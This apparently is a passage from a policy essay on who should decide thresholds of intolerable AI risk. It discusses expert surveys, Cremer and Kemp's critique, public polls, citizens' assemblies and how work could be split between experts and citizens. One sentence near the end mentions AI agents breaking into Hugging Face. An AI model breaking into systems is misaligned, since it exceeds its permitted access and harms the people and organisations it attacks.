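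In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should decide. Of the 379 experts they invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024, though not all answered every question. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
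| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that companies should decide alone received the lowest rating in the survey. The experts agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can affect the choice of thresholds. They were neutral about governments and companies deciding together, for example with governments setting the outer bounds and companies setting the individual thresholds. European and Californian law work roughly like this today.

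The support for panels is less informative than it looks. Schuett and colleagues sent 268 of their invitations to members of an OECD expert network that advises governments, so many participants already took part in this sort of consultation. A panel also needs a rule for settling disagreements, and the survey doesn't establish who should have the deciding vote if civil society members would reject a model and company members would release it.

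The experts thought input from academic and research institutions mattered most (1.43) and input from the public least (0.66), with people directly affected by the risks at 1.04. Of nine possible ways to justify a threshold, people's preferences about risk drew the least agreement. Some participants warned that the public, including the people most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. An open consultation that ran alongside the expert survey attracted only 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey.

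### Whose catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to leaving such decisions to a small group of experts. They criticise the field of existential risk studies, which has influenced much of the debate about catastrophic AI. The field's best-known definitions are about the loss of humanity's future potential, not just the deaths of people alive today. Under an early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" counts as an existential catastrophe. If people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, that would be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

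Few people would agree with that. Cremer and Kemp argue that the definition depends on three uncommon beliefs: that humans should use technology to become something better, that more happy lives always make the world better, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes the second belief. In a 2007 survey of a leading transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual belief may still be correct, but they object that people who hold such beliefs have growing influence over which risks governments take seriously and how they respond.

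Cremer and Kemp argue that people's views of what makes a catastrophe bad affect which AI policies they favour. Somebody who thinks humanity's potential depends on advanced technology will see a long halt to AI research as dangerous in itself and prefer research into making AI safe. Somebody without that belief may find a halt the obvious answer, though both might estimate the same chance that AI will kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp would therefore study how likely a catastrophe is separately from what makes it bad. They write that "choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour," and would put policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

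This criticism applies to some AI lists more than others. California's law and OpenAI's framework define catastrophe by deaths, injuries and financial damage, which requires no view about the distant future. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to agree that extinction is worth avoiding. Their argument applies better to what a short list leaves out, and to the judgment that the losses from stopping development would be too great. On those questions, a few hundred people, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, have had far more influence than anyone else.

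Their claim that democracies will also make better decisions is harder to defend. It relies partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. But the members of Hong and Page's groups all agree on what counts as a better solution. The result supports having varied specialists estimate a risk, but it doesn't help with setting a limit when people disagree about which outcome they want, as they usually do.

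Cremer and Kemp also expect voters to restrain extreme measures taken in the name of safety, but one of their own examples, the Patriot Act, is evidence against this. It gave the government sweeping surveillance powers and became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, with only one senator voting against it. A stronger and simpler democratic argument is that people who have to live with a risk should have a say in whether to take it.

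### What the public has said

The best evidence on whom people want in charge comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each participant saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

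Whether a proposal put safety or innovation first had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%. They also preferred governments over firms and international over national rules, but much less strongly, by about 3 percentage points each.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national rules |
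|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

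The two countries with the most powerful AI industries were the only ones whose people did not favour international rules. People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did, though they still preferred it to innovation. This partly supports Cremer and Kemp, since the people who write AI policy mostly belong to that group. But the study didn't offer experts or citizens' assemblies as alternatives, and it asked about regulation in general, not about how much risk is too much.

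Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey in Australia in which 80% of 933 respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Noetel uses the results to argue for stricter regulation, and they suggest that many Australians are more cautious than the industry. But a government still has to decide what to do when half the public rejects a bargain and half does not. A poll also records what people think before they have heard the arguments.

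Citizens' assemblies try to remedy this by giving a randomly chosen group time to learn and discuss. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in which 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. 734 people answered a survey, and 177 of them were willing to attend. These volunteers had more university education than the other respondents, and a smaller share were on the political right, so the organisers adjusted the final draw to make the group more representative.

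The participants made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term research funding, labels for work made by humans, and help for people changing careers. They also wanted limits on how far AI can decide things by itself, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". Catastrophic risk was not one of their five main issues, although 63% of respondents to the earlier survey were very worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's proposals have no legal force, but its members hoped that politicians would adopt them.

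Public input has changed the rules that at least one company uses to train its AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic later added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it used to train its Claude models. But that principle concerns good behaviour, and no company or government appears to have changed a category or threshold of intolerable risk because a citizens' assembly asked it to.

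Campaigners want more citizens' assemblies. *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (University of Edinburgh, 2026) describes a report that urges the Scottish and UK governments to use one. But an assembly in Edinburgh or Lausanne would represent only one country. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance attracted 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but they were not chosen by lot to represent the world's population.

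Voters have set a firm limit on a dangerous technology before. In 1978 Austria had a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and held a referendum on whether to start it. Voters refused by 50.5% to 49.5%. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the plant has never run. The main weakness of referendums is that people can vote on something other than the question asked. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor.

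### Dividing the work

Sceptics reply that the public lacks the knowledge to make these decisions and can't safely acquire some of it. Few people can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a virus, and showing them the advice could be dangerous. Intelligence agencies won't tell 40 randomly chosen citizens what they know about terrorist groups.

Many supporters of assemblies answer that citizens don't need to do this part of the job. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* proposes that experts explain what is possible and the public deliberate about what is desirable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the work in more detail. Assemblies would decide what a society values and how much risk it will bear. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, which requires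 speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy. Before an emergency, an assembly would set limits on what officials could do, and afterwards it would judge whether they had kept to them.

A citizens' assembly could not have met while AI agents were breaking into Hugging Face, but it could have decided in advance when a company must shut its agents down and whom it must tell. Citizens could also set a limit on the risk of an epidemic without learning how to cause one. They would need to know how many people might die, how likely that is, and what they would give up by refusing the model.

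Estimating a risk also involves value judgements, so the division is less clean than it sounds. Suppose an assembly decides that no model may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a major epidemic. Specialists put a new model's contribution at 1 in a million, but say it could be as high as 1 in 10,000. The model is within the limit on their best estimate but not on their cautious one. If nobody has told the specialists which estimate to use, they end up deciding how careful society should be, and few other people will notice.

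An assembly should therefore decide how to treat uncertainty as well as where to set the limit. It will probably need to meet more than once, because its members can't weigh the consequences of a limit until specialists have explained them. If the first limit rules out every model that can assist with medical research, for example, members may want to reconsider it, or they may decide to accept that loss.

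Secret evidence is a harder problem, since citizens would have to trust an estimate they could not check. Specialists from several institutions, with security clearance and no financial interest in the model, could each make an estimate and publish how much their estimates differed. Their estimates would be less reassuring than open evidence, but better than relying on the developer's. Many of the people who now know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, so governments would have to pay for independent specialists and give them access.

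Elected governments would still have to turn an assembly's limit into law. Forty people chosen by lot may be more typical of the public than a parliament is, but nobody can vote them out, and a company has no duty to obey them. Britain divided the work similarly for Canvey Island, where engineers estimated the risk and ministers decided whether it was tolerable. An assembly would give ministers better evidence of what people will accept, and make it more awkward for them to set a different limit without explaining why.
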